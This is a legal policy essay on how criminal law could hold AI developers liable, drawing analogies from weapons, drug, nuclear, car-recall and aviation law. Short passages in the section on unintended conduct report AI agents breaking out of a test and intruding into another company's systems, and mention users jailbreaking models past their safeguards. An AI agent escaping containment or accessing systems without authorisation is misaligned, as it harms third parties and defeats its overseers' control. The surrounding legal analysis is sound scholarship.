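In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse, and Park said he had relied on his subordinates to deal with the problem. He was fined $250. Under the ruling, an officer is responsible if he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so, but he can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

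In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), an appeals court voted two to one to uphold three-month jail sentences for two executives of an Iowa egg company. They had pleaded guilty to misdemeanours after a 2010 salmonella outbreak that may have sickened 56,000 people, although they had not known that the eggs were contaminated. One judge in the majority thought the offence required negligence, which he found in the record. The dissenting judge objected to imprisoning people without proof of a guilty mind.

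The three-month sentences in *DeCoster* were far shorter than 20 years. The case suggests that a court might accept a short sentence for an AI executive who failed to make sure staff carried out required safety tests, but it gives little support to a long sentence for one who neither knew nor suspected that a model was dangerous. The Supreme Court has treated light penalties as one reason for not requiring a guilty mind, and it has never approved the doctrine for a serious felony. The superintelligence bill avoids this problem by requiring recklessness.

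If nobody can reliably remove a capability from Heron, the chief executive may also be able to argue in her defence that she was powerless to repair it, whereas Park could have had the warehouse cleaned and sealed against rodents. This argument would not help her much, because she could still have refused to release Heron.

### The company's own files

Prosecutors would look for most of their evidence in Larkfield's files, because these show what Heron could do, who knew about it and when. Test logs are timestamped, access records show who opened the report, and the minutes of a release meeting show who voted to go ahead. *Operational Agency* (2026) compares such logs and risk assessments to the internal safety reports that American courts have long accepted in product liability cases as proof that a company knew of a danger or could have foreseen it.

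A developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability is strong evidence that it was aware of the risk, even if it is poor evidence that the capability exists. The developer's defense would then have to rely on what it did about the risk.

Larkfield would struggle to keep the files from a prosecutor. American companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, so a court can order them to hand over their records. Confidential letters between Larkfield and its lawyers may be privileged, but copying test results to a lawyer does not make the results privileged. The same files could also clear the developer that tested carefully, since they would show the score of 32 and the effort that went into it. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls it in some respects "perverse" to rely only on liability after the event, because society depends on developers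 to discover the risks.

A Chinese prosecution shows how direct the evidence of a developer's knowledge can be. The developers of a companion chatbot were charged with producing obscene material for profit. Investigators examined 12,495 chat segments, of which 3,618 counted as obscene. According to ComplexDiscovery, the court documents relied on the developers' own standing instructions to the model, which included "explicit sexual content is allowed". Their review system checked only the characters' background stories. Few frontier developers will have left such direct written evidence about biological weapons.

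### When nobody intended what the model did

A person who deliberately uses a model to commit a crime is as guilty as if he had used any other tool. Guilt is harder to establish when the model does something that neither its user nor its developer wanted. US hacking law, for instance, generally applies only when someone intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's agents, not its staff, broke into Hugging Face, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant them to.

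Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* points out that American and English rules on corporate crime both require a human with a guilty mind. An AI system is not an employee, so the law does not automatically attribute its plans to the company. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that laws that depend on intention might therefore exempt the use of AI from liability. They would judge the people who design and use these systems by objective standards such as reasonable care. Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, asks whether the traditional categories of criminal law, including causation and mens rea, can handle harm involving AI.

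The gap is narrower than it looks because prosecutors can look for fault in what people did earlier, such as giving an agent internet access or ignoring a warning. Each incident also makes that fault easier to prove. Before July 2026, a developer might have said that it never expected its agents to break out of a test and attack another company. A developer that runs the same test today with the same weak isolation can hardly say that, so a law against recklessly causing such an intrusion would cover that developer.

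Florida's attorney general has tried to apply criminal law to a different situation, in which a person may have used a chatbot's answers to plan an attack. Mondaq's *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers* describes his criminal investigation of OpenAI over allegations that the man accused of a deadly shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 had asked ChatGPT about weapons, timing and location. The article identifies mens rea, the mental state required for a crime, as the central difficulty. A company normally has to intend to help with a crime to be an accomplice, and knowing that a few of its millions of customers are probably violent does not amount to that intent.

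The developer may also argue that a user broke the chain of causation by jailbreaking the model (tricking it into ignoring its safeguards). *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow this defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, and would make the developer prove who the user was and what he did. Limiting the defence to sophisticated jailbreaks is sensible, because otherwise a developer could benefit from its own weak safeguards. But American prosecutors normally have to prove causation beyond reasonable doubt, so a legislature would have to shift that burden expressly and might face a constitutional challenge. The defence would be irrelevant under a ban on possessing the capability, because the developer would have committed that crime before anyone used the model.

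If somebody dies, British prosecutors can charge the company without proving what any one person knew. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a company is guilty if the way it manages its activities causes a death and falls far below what could reasonably be expected, and senior management played a substantial part in the failure. The penalty is an unlimited fine. A jury could convict Larkfield because its managers left safety testing understaffed and ignored complaints about it, even if nobody there knew what Heron could do.

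## How does the law ban weapons and substances by what they can do?

Laws that define a forbidden weapon or drug by its effects usually also require the prosecution to prove a harmful purpose. Almost any useful chemical can poison somebody, so a ban based on toxicity alone would cover bleach. Where possession alone is a crime, legislators normally list the banned items or specify a material that a laboratory can identify. The British ban on psychoactive substances comes closest to a ban on a capability, because it covers anything that can affect a person's mind, whatever its ingredients.

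| Offence | What makes the thing illegal | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons (US) | It is toxic, and the holder has no peaceful purpose for it | Knowing possession or use |
| Listed germs and toxins (US) | It is on the list, and the holder has not registered | Knowing possession |
| Drug analogues (US) | It resembles a banned drug in structure and in real or claimed effect | Knowing its legal status, or knowing those features |
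| Possessing psychoactive substances with intent to supply (UK) | It can affect the mind | Knowing or suspecting that it can, and intending to supply it for that effect |
| Atomic weapons (US) | Its principal purpose is to be a weapon or to help develop one | Knowing participation |

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on living things can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. A toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research or medicine, and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It allows a waterworks to store tonnes of chlorine but makes the same gas a chemical weapon when an army puts it into bombs.

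The wording on types and quantities lets inspectors check something besides the owner's stated intentions. A laboratory that studies antidotes to the nerve agent sarin needs grams of it, so a tonne would contradict its stated purpose.

The Convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which mainly determine what governments must declare and let inspectors see. The ban also covers chemicals that are not on these lists. The people who poisoned Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018 used a Novichok nerve agent, a type that was not on any schedule until 2020. It was already a chemical weapon in 2018 because it was toxic and they intended to poison someone with it.

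In the United States, section 229 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly develop, possess or use a chemical weapon. The sentence can be any number of years in prison, or death if somebody dies. Congress copied the Convention's broad definition of a chemical weapon, and prosecutors used the law against Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist whose husband had made her closest friend pregnant. Bond wanted to give the friend a rash and spread two toxic chemicals on her car door, mailbox and door knob at least 24 times, and the friend got a burn on her thumb that she rinsed with water.

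Bond's conduct fitted the statute's definition because both chemicals could kill in high enough doses and revenge is not a peaceful purpose. But in *Bond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court refused to apply the statute to what the Congressional Research Service (2014) calls a "run of the mill" assault. The majority noted that the government's reading would cover a parent who thinks of poisoning the goldfish with a few drops of vinegar. It gave weight to the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" and required a clear sign that Congress had meant to take over the prosecution of local crimes from the states.

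Justice Scalia agreed that Bond should win, but only because he thought Congress lacked the power to punish her under this law. He considered the definition perfectly clear. In his view, the majority had made a broad law "broad and unintelligible", because people now had to guess which chemicals and circumstances an ordinary person would associate with chemical warfare. His criticism is fair, because a court that narrows a ban to avoid absurd results can make its boundary harder to find.

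The fictional developer Larkfield could not rely on the *Bond* majority's concern for local crime, because training a frontier model is not a local dispute. The point about ordinary meaning would help it more. If prosecutors applied a ban on "superintelligence" to a coding assistant, the defence could argue that no ordinary speaker would call it that. *Bond* has helped defendants less when the substance is plainly a weapon. An Ohio man who kept ricin, a deadly poison made from castor beans, in his freezer tried the same argument and lost in 2015.

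Section 175 of the American law on biological weapons contains two main offences. Someone who knowingly possesses a biological agent "for use as a weapon" can go to prison for life. A lesser offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, covers knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify in the circumstances. For this lesser offence, the prosecution does not have to show that the person wanted to hurt anyone.

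That lesser offence would suit some AI systems well. A developer who trained a customer-service bot on methods for spreading pathogens through the air would struggle to justify it. Larkfield could justify its model Heron much more easily, because a general model's knowledge of biology helps students, doctors and drug companies. The test also leaves investigators wide discretion over unusual but harmless people. In 2004 the FBI investigated Steve Kurtz, an artist who grew harmless bacteria for exhibitions, under the biological weapons law. Prosecutors charged him with mail and wire fraud instead, and a judge dismissed the case four years later.

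Congress banned unregistered possession of the most dangerous germs and toxins, whatever the owner's purpose. The government keeps a list of these "select agents", which includes the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax, and anyone who wants to hold one must register and pass a background check. Under section 175b, knowingly possessing one without registration carries up to five years in prison, even if the owner is trying to develop a vaccine. A prosecutor has to identify the agent and show that the owner knowingly had it and had not registered.

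Lists can leave out dangerous substances. In 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge against William Gibbs for possessing ricin without registering. Ricin was a select agent, but Congress had amended the statute carelessly, and its cross-reference left out the part of the regulations that named ricin. Congress corrected the mistake in 2019. The general offences in sections 175 and 229 are still needed for dangers that no list names yet.

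### Drugs that resemble banned drugs

Drug makers can get around a list of banned drugs by slightly changing a molecule. Congress responded in 1986 with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act. Most courts read the law to set two requirements for an analogue. Its chemical structure must be "substantially similar" to that of a drug on one of the two strictest lists, and it must either have a substantially similar or greater effect on the nervous system or be sold by someone who claims or intends that it will. The law treats an analogue meant for human consumption like the most strictly controlled drugs.

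Chemists have no agreed scale for how similar two molecules are, and experts can disagree about the same pair. Moving one atom can leave a drug's effect unchanged or destroy it. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado held that the law was too vague to apply to a drug called alphaethyltryptamine. The government's own chemists had disagreed about whether its structure was substantially similar to those of two banned hallucinogens.

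*Forbes* has had little influence, and the appeals courts have consistently upheld the Act. They have stressed that the disagreement among the government's chemists in that case was unusual, and that prosecutors must also prove that the drug has similar effects and was intended for human consumption. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) added alphaethyltryptamine to the banned list in 1993.

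*McFadden v. United States* (2015) settled what a seller has to know. Stephen McFadden supplied a Virginia video shop with "bath salts", stimulant powders that he compared to cocaine and methamphetamine. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors can prove knowledge by showing that the seller knew the law controlled the substance, even if he did not know which substance it was. Alternatively, they can show that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he believed it was legal. The second option follows the same principle as the acid-shipping case.

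The government can also act quickly against a named drug. Under a procedure called temporary scheduling, officials may ban a substance after 30 days' notice if necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. They must consider the pattern and extent of abuse and the risk to public health. The order lasts up to two years and can be extended for one more while officials decide whether to make the ban permanent.

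In *Touby v. United States* (1991), a couple convicted over a designer drug sold as "Euphoria" argued that Congress could not let officials create crimes by order. The Supreme Court disagreed, because Congress had limited the power and a defendant could challenge the order at trial. Congress could let an official name a dangerous model on similar terms. The order would give owners clear notice, and only possession after it took effect would be a crime. But downloaded copies of a model never run out, unlike the supply of a drug, which can still shrink if officials ban the drug while it is spreading.

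Legislators can also ban a whole family of molecules. In July 2025 Congress permanently banned a broad class of fentanyl-related substances, defined by their chemical structure. The class includes molecules that nobody has ever made, so some may turn out to be harmless or medically useful. In Britain, Iversen and Gibbons, who led the government's advisory council on drugs and its committee on new substances, told ministers that it was hard for structural definitions to keep up with synthetic cannabinoids, laboratory-made drugs that imitate cannabis. They preferred to define these drugs by their effect, activating a brain receptor called CB1, because a simple biochemical test can detect it.

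### A ban defined by an effect on the mind

Britain went much further with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, a response to "legal highs" that shops sold openly because no drug law yet named them. Under the Act, a substance is psychoactive if consuming it can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. This definition covers even small or harmless effects, but Parliament exempted alcohol, tobacco, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicinal products and drugs that other laws already controlled.

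The law sets no minimum dose or strength of effect, so courts do not have to decide how psychoactive a substance must be to be banned. This spares them much of the difficulty they would have with Heron. Exemptions take the place of a threshold, which is why a café owner can sell coffee without committing a crime.

The Act punishes simple possession only in prisons and other places of custody, where the maximum sentence is two years. Making, supplying or importing the substance, or possessing it with intent to supply, carries up to seven years. A person is guilty of possession with intent to supply only if he knows or suspects that the substance is psychoactive and intends to supply it for consumption for its effects. Supply requires only that he ought to have suspected that the substance was psychoactive, and that he knew somebody was likely to take it for its effects or was reckless about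 that likelihood. A caterer who sells a gas for whipping cream therefore does not commit the supply offence unless he at least realises that buyers are likely to inhale it.

### Testing cells instead of people

Prosecutors cannot feed an unknown powder to volunteers, so they rely on a laboratory substitute. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) describes the procedure:

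1. A forensic laboratory matches the seized substance to a reference sample of a known compound.
2. If scientists have already tested that compound, the government supplies statements about the results and from an expert witness.
3. If they have not, the police or other enforcement agency can commission a test and then decide whether to prosecute.

Mind Hacks' *The science of the Psychoactive Drugs Act* (2016) explains that technicians run the tests by adding the substance to cells in a dish and checking whether it binds to and activates one of a set of receptors, including CB1 and a receptor on which tranquillisers such as Valium act. Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, says the tests are meant to determine whether a substance "is capable of causing a psychoactive effect", which is nearly the wording of the Act.

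Tests on cells in a dish can wrongly predict how a compound affects people. A compound may activate the receptor in cells but break down in the body before it reaches the brain. Another might intoxicate people through a receptor that the technicians did not test. Defendants charged over synthetic cannabinoids argued that the tests did not prove enough, but the Home Office reports that several Crown Court judges found that the Act covered the drugs. Those rulings do not bind other courts. The judges had good reason to infer the drugs' effects on people from the tests, because scientists already knew a great deal about how drugs that activate CB1 affect people.

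Testers who assess Heron make a similar inference when they use harmless laboratory puzzles in place of a pathogen. They have much less evidence about whether success at the puzzles predicts success at making a weapon, and they can't collect it because that would require someone to try making one.

### The laughing gas cases

The euphoric effects of nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, have been known for more than two centuries, and Parliament had the gas in mind when it passed the Act. Yet in August 2017 two trials collapsed, at Southwark and Taunton, after judges accepted that the gas, which anaesthetists use, was a medicinal product and therefore exempt, as Chemistry World's *Nitrous oxide causes UK drug law confusion* reported. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Home Office will continue to pursue ‘hippy crack’ cases*, the prosecution's own expert had told a court that the exemption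 applied.

For a few weeks, a defendant's chances depended on which judge heard the case. In September, a minister told the House of Lords that the two outcomes did not bind other courts and that the government had no plans for a formal review in response (Hansard, 2017). The barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2017) called the Act's definition "unhelpfully vague and overly inclusive".

Four people convicted over nitrous oxide then tried to appeal. One of them, Sonny Chapman, had 408 canisters and several bags of balloons in his car and another 13,800 canisters in a storage unit. The jury did not believe his claim that nearly all the canisters were for whipping cream in his catering business.

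In *R v Chapman & Ors* (2017), the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions and held that whether something is a medicinal product depends on the facts of each case, including how people use it and whether that use benefits health. The same gas can therefore be a medicine in a hospital and an illegal drug at a festival. In this case, the canisters came from the catering trade, and the buyers wanted to get high.

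On the eve of the hearing, the defence added a written argument by David Nutt, a professor of neuropsychopharmacology, that nobody had proved nitrous oxide psychoactive in the Act's sense. He thought at least some of its effects might come from relaxed blood vessels rather than direct action on the brain. He argued that only a brain-scanning study of volunteers who inhaled the gas could settle the matter.

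The court refused to consider this as new evidence. It said that such a study might satisfy a scientist but was "not a legal necessity", and that the Act does not distinguish direct from indirect effects. Nutt had not explained how the gas could relieve pain and put patients to sleep without affecting the nervous system, nor had he offered studies with contrary findings. In 2018 the same court ruled in another case that nitrous oxide is capable of producing a psychoactive effect, and that ruling bound the lower courts.

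A prosecutor in an AI case could quote *Chapman* to answer the objection that a test falls short of the best imaginable experiment. But the judges could rely on two and a half centuries of evidence that the gas makes people laugh, and a new model has no such history. If the statute banned a model for what it can help someone do, *Chapman* would still support ignoring whether that help comes from the model's own knowledge or from a search tool.

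Parliament eventually added nitrous oxide to the older Misuse of Drugs Act, which names the substances it controls. Since November 2023 it has been a Class C drug, and possessing it for unlawful inhalation is a crime.

### What the British ban achieved

Most of the Act's success came before any case went to court. Many shops stopped selling legal highs before the Act took effect in May 2016. Six months later, police had counted 332 retailers that no longer sold them and 31 specialist shops that had closed. Shopkeepers could tell that Spice, a synthetic cannabinoid, was now illegal without knowing how it acts on receptors.

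There were few prosecutions. The Home Office counted 272 in England, Wales and Scotland, mostly up to the end of 2017, with 183 convictions and 173 sentences. England and Wales had 215 of these in 2017, compared with about 42,000 prosecutions under the Misuse of Drugs Act. Prosecutions in Scotland began only in May 2017, because Scottish law requires corroboration and officials first had to prepare suitable evidence on each drug. Of the offences with a known outcome in England and Wales, 40% led to a charge, while 42% went no further because of problems with evidence or because prosecution was not in the public interest. The published figures don't separate those reasons, so they don't show how often cases failed because of the definition itself.

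The Act also allows milder measures. Police or councils can serve a notice telling someone to stop selling, and a court can make an order, which it is a crime to disobey. By early 2018, police had issued nine notices and the courts had made no orders. The Home Office suggests these measures were rarely used because most visible sales had already ended, or because officers found arrests more effective.

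Use of the new drugs fell considerably among adults, mainly because fewer people aged 16 to 24 took them. But street dealers replaced shops as the main source, particularly of synthetic cannabinoids. New substances kept appearing, the drugs became stronger, and use in prisons stayed high or rose. Nitrous oxide use did not seem to change. The Home Office concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), by the drug reform campaign group Transform, described the same review as an admission of extensive failure. Both conclusions rest on before-and-after figures, because the ban covered the whole country at once and researchers had no region without it to compare.

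The two readings can be reconciled because the ban worked against shops, which had premises and something to lose, and much less well against dealers who already broke the law. A ban on a capability would probably have a similarly uneven effect on AI developers. Larkfield would comply or close, but a hobbyist with a downloaded copy of Heron would be more like the dealers.

### Nuclear weapons and the 20-year sentence

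American law defines an atomic weapon as a device that uses atomic energy and whose principal purpose is to be a weapon or to help develop one, so a court does not need proof that the device would explode. Building an atomic weapon requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make and easy for a laboratory to identify. The law separately requires a licence to hold these materials.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could build a bomb. AI developers are similarly cautious when they say they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, but plutonium is easier to measure because inspectors can weigh it.

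A laboratory test can provide direct evidence of what a substance is. In January 2025, Takeshi Ebisawa, whom US prosecutors described as a leader of a Japanese crime syndicate, pleaded guilty to trafficking nuclear material from Myanmar. He had dealt with an undercover agent, and an American laboratory established that the samples contained uranium and weapons-grade plutonium. Prosecutors did not have to show that anyone could have built a bomb with the material.

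The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Senator Sanders' office, compares the bill's 20-year maximum sentence to penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons but does not name a statute. The closest match is section 832 of the federal criminal code, which sets a 20-year maximum for willfully taking part in a nuclear weapons programme of a terrorist group or a state sponsor of terrorism, or for knowingly giving such a programme material support. Section 831 sets the same maximum for many offences involving nuclear material, including the trafficking to which Ebisawa pleaded guilty.

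Making an atomic bomb is a more serious crime. Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone who knowingly takes part in developing or possessing an atomic weapon without authority faces 25 years to life in prison. The superintelligence bill's penalty is milder than the penalty for making a bomb, which is the conduct its sponsors mention.

The bill is much stricter on the accused than the nuclear offences are, because it requires only recklessness, while they require knowledge, intention or willfulness. The higher standard hardly hinders nuclear prosecutors, because nobody enriches uranium and assembles a warhead by accident. But a developer can train a model for ordinary work and find a forbidden trait in it afterwards. The nuclear comparison therefore supports the length of the bill's sentence better than it supports imposing that sentence on someone who never intended to create what the bill forbids.

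### What carries over to AI models

Chemists can test a compound once and use the result in every later case, because the compound is the same wherever police find it. Courts could treat published weights similarly. If experts proved that Heron's weights can guide a novice through making a pathogen, a prosecutor could compare digital fingerprints to show that a downloaded copy was identical, and no one would have to repeat the test.

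However, even slight further training would change the fingerprint, and the prosecutor would then have to show that the altered model still had the capability. A finding that Heron is safe is even less durable. A powder that has no effect on people will have none next year either, but the same Heron file could fail a capability test today and pass it next year because somebody had written a better harness or connected it to a new tool. A law could therefore rely on an old test to show that an unchanged file is dangerous, but not that it is safe.

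The general purpose criterion applies better to people than to models. It would cover a developer who builds a system to help terrorists, and a user who asks any model for help with an attack. It cannot distinguish one model from another, because a single copy of Heron may help a student, a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner in the same minute. By contrast, a jury can decide what a canister of nitrous oxide was for, because it goes into either a dessert or a balloon. Quantity does not help distinguish models either, since one copy can serve any number of people.

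Britain's way of avoiding thresholds would be hard to copy for AI. Parliament could ban every substance with a psychoactive effect because it could name the familiar products it wanted to keep legal. A ban on every system that gives a novice any help with a biological weapon would cover search engines, online libraries and most language models. Legislators could exempt those by name, but new general-purpose products appear much more often than new kinds of food or drink. Legislators would soon have to set a threshold for how much help is too much.

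Drug sellers have also found a way around broad definitions. After China banned synthetic cannabinoids as a class in 2021, sellers began to offer unfinished versions and do-it-yourself kits online, leaving the last step of the synthesis to the buyer (Deventer, Krotulski and Stove, 2025). An AI developer could similarly publish a model that falls below a legal limit, together with the data and instructions for training it past the limit.

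The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by also covering precursors, the ingredients for toxic chemicals, under the same test of purpose. The superintelligence bills use the word "precursor" too, but while a chemist can write down the reaction that turns an ingredient into sarin, nobody can yet describe the steps that lead from a model that speeds up research to a superintelligence. Nuclear law can rely on a physical bottleneck, because a bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium. Computing power is the nearest equivalent for AI, though a model that needs a vast data centre for training can fit on a portable drive afterwards.

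## How does the law get hazardous products and sites repaired?

American law makes someone responsible for repairing dangerous cars, aircraft and polluted land, and lets officials order the repair. Prison is mostly for people who deceive the regulator or knowingly endanger others. Designing a car that turns out to be defective, or owning land that turns out to be contaminated, is not in itself a crime. Repair duties have worked best when officials could find every dangerous product or site, test it and apply a known remedy before the harm spread. An AI model offered as a service meets some of those conditions, and a model with public weights meets hardly any.

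| | Cars | Aircraft | Hazardous waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A defect that poses an unreasonable risk | An unsafe condition that other aircraft of the same design probably share | A release of a hazardous substance, or the threat of one |
| Who repairs | The manufacturer, free of charge | The airline or other operator | Polluters and owners, or the government at their expense |
| Who checks | The manufacturer counts its own repairs | Mechanics sign for the work and inspectors audit the records | Officials, by sampling soil and water |
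| Where criminal law enters | Deceiving the regulator | Deceiving the regulator or falsifying records | Hiding a release, illegal dumping, or knowingly endangering people |

### Recalls of defective cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve cars before manufacturers build them, but it can order a recall afterwards, as the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* explains. Manufacturers must act on any safety-related defect, and the statute defines safety as protecting the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, death or injury. California and New York dropped that phrase while drafting their AI laws.

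The phrase works for cars partly because courts have made it more concrete. *United States v. General Motors* (1975) concerned wheels that broke on pickup trucks. A federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation, and that the government does not have to find the engineering cause. Normal operation includes misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as overloading the truck. Under a similar rule, the fictional developer Larkfield could not avoid responsibility by blaming users who jailbreak its model Heron, because everyone in the industry expects them to try. But the court's test depends on counting failures, which a regulator cannot do for an epidemic that has not happened.

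Once a manufacturer decides that a defect affects safety, it has five working days to tell NHTSA. According to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), it must also write to owners within 60 days, offer a free remedy, and report its progress every quarter for two years and then annually for three. In another General Motors case, a federal court ruled in 1983 that a manufacturer cannot avoid these duties by never deciding whether a defect affects safety.

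If the manufacturer does nothing, officials can test the vehicle themselves. Under *49 USC 30118*, they must notify the manufacturer as soon as they initially decide that the vehicle is defective, and include the information behind that decision. The manufacturer can respond with its own evidence before officials issue a final order. Disobeying the order leads to civil penalties.

The final step, getting the cars fixed, is the weakest. For recalls between 2010 and 2022, the major manufacturers had repaired only 61% of the vehicles by the fifth quarter of each recall. The rate was about 80% when owners heard within 60 days that a remedy was available, and about 50% when they had to wait a year. Older cars are repaired less often because they have changed hands and seldom go back to a dealer. Mercedes-Benz repaired 12% of its recalled cars with Takata airbags, which could explode and spray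 metal at the driver, compared with about 70% of the cars in its other recalls. NHTSA cannot verify the manufacturers' counts.

Criminal law applies when somebody lies about the defect. After Firestone tyres came apart on Ford Explorers, Congress passed the U.S. Code's *§ 30170. Criminal Penalties* in 2000. It allows up to 15 years in prison for people who break the law against false statements when reporting to NHTSA, if they specifically intend to mislead the government about defects that have killed or seriously injured someone. Prosecutors can bring this charge only if the Secretary of Transportation asks them to.

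Under the section's safe harbour, a person escapes punishment if he did not know at the time that the violation would lead to a fatal or serious accident, and if he corrects the report within a reasonable time, which NHTSA's regulations set at 30 days. The Sanders and Casar bill lacks a similar clause. Such a clause would need to cover making and possessing the model as well as bad reporting. The car law's safe harbour covers only bad reporting because making the defective car was never a crime.

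### The General Motors ignition switch

In 2001 and early 2002, a supplier tested an ignition switch for General Motors (GM) and found that the key turned too easily. GM required a torque of at least 15 newton-centimetres, and the switch repeatedly fell short. The engineer in charge wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and approved it anyway, according to facts GM later admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015).

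A bump from the driver's knee could switch off a moving car, along with its power steering, power brakes and airbags. Customers and journalists complained about stalling almost at once. In June 2005, two GM safety executives drove a Chevrolet Cobalt and reproduced the stalling, but the company told a newspaper that the stalling was not a safety issue. Its engineers had not yet connected it with the airbags. GM also turned down a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

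By the spring of 2012, some GM staff knew that the switch could disable the airbags and that people had died. GM told NHTSA in February 2014, about 20 months later, and recalled some 700,000 cars. By March, the recall covered more than 2 million. The company acknowledged 15 deaths, the last after its staff had understood the danger. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) counted at least 124 deaths, and the Juneau Empire's *GM will pay $900M over deadly ignition switch scandal* linked the switches to at least 169.

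GM paid a $35 million civil penalty in 2014. In September 2015 it forfeited $900 million and accepted an independent monitor, and prosecutors agreed to drop the criminal charges after three years if the company kept to the deal. A judge dismissed the charges in 2018. Prosecutors had not charged any employees when they announced the agreement.

A U.S. Department of Justice footnote points out that missing the five-day deadline carried no criminal penalty, even when the delay was outrageous. Prosecutors therefore charged GM with scheming to conceal facts from NHTSA and with defrauding people who bought used cars that GM had certified as safe. To prove those charges, they needed evidence of what GM knew and what it told people, but they did not need to measure how dangerous the switch was.

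NHTSA could have tested the switch in an afternoon, but nobody gave it a reason to. A regulator that can test AI models will have the same problem if a developer's staff record a worrying result as a customer complaint.

### Aircraft that may not fly until repaired

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of an airliner before it carries passengers. If the FAA later finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive. The directive tells operators what to inspect, replace or stop doing, and by when. An operator may propose another method if it is safe enough. A mechanic records the work in each aircraft's log, which an inspector can check.

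It is illegal to fly an aircraft that does not comply with an airworthiness directive. A car owner can ignore a recall notice and keep driving, but an airline that ignores a directive loses the use of an expensive aircraft. An AI law could similarly ban running a model until it is repaired. The ban would be simple to enforce against a cloud provider but nearly impossible to enforce against someone with a copy at home.

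When the danger is urgent, the FAA can ground a whole fleet. It grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013, after a battery caught fire in one plane and a battery in another overheated and smoked during a flight. Boeing could not establish why the batteries had failed. It redesigned them to make them less likely to fail, and put each one in a steel box that could contain a fire and vent the smoke outside. The FAA let the planes fly again that April. It accepted containment because engineers could test the box by starting a battery fire inside it.

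The FAA also learns about dangers before a crash, because it gives people a reason to report their own mistakes. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs so that the FAA does not receive their names. A pilot who files within ten days generally avoids a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots with a violation in the previous five years. European Union law similarly protects people who report aviation incidents, except after wilful misconduct or a very serious disregard of an obvious risk.

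### How repair failed on the 737 MAX

Boeing sold the 737 MAX as an update that pilots of its older 737s could fly with little extra training. But it had added an automatic system, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down. According to the charge Boeing later admitted, two of its employees misled the FAA about a change that let MCAS operate in more situations. The FAA therefore left MCAS out of its report on pilot training, and the manuals and training that relied on the report also omitted it.

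On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia and killed 189 people. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that covered only how pilots should respond if the system pushed the nose down. In an internal analysis that December, the FAA estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the design. The agency let the planes fly while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people.

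In its 2026 decision *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit attributed both crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS. Accident investigators also blamed the design, which relied on a single sensor. Boeing's deception explains why the FAA knew too little when it approved the training, but it doesn't fully explain why the FAA kept the planes flying after the first crash, when it had its own estimate of the danger. That estimate of fifteen crashes over decades may have seemed to leave time for a repair, but the second crash came less than five months after the first.

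The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after most other countries had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months. It then required new software that compared two sensors, along with simulator training for pilots. The FAA's first order, issued before the grounding, had been too weak, but the later requirements resulted in a proper repair.

The criminal case took longer and achieved less. In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed the same day to defer the prosecution if Boeing paid $2.5 billion and improved its compliance. In 2022, a jury acquitted the only individual charged, a former chief technical pilot. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a MAX in flight two days before the agreement was due to expire, as the families' lawyer recalls in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh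 Conspiracy, 2026).

That May, prosecutors decided that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to build a proper programme against fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the plea deal in December 2024, according to the case history in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The department then changed course and in May 2025 agreed not to prosecute at all. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) breaks down what Boeing promised in return:

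- a fine of $243.6 million
- $444.5 million for the victims' families
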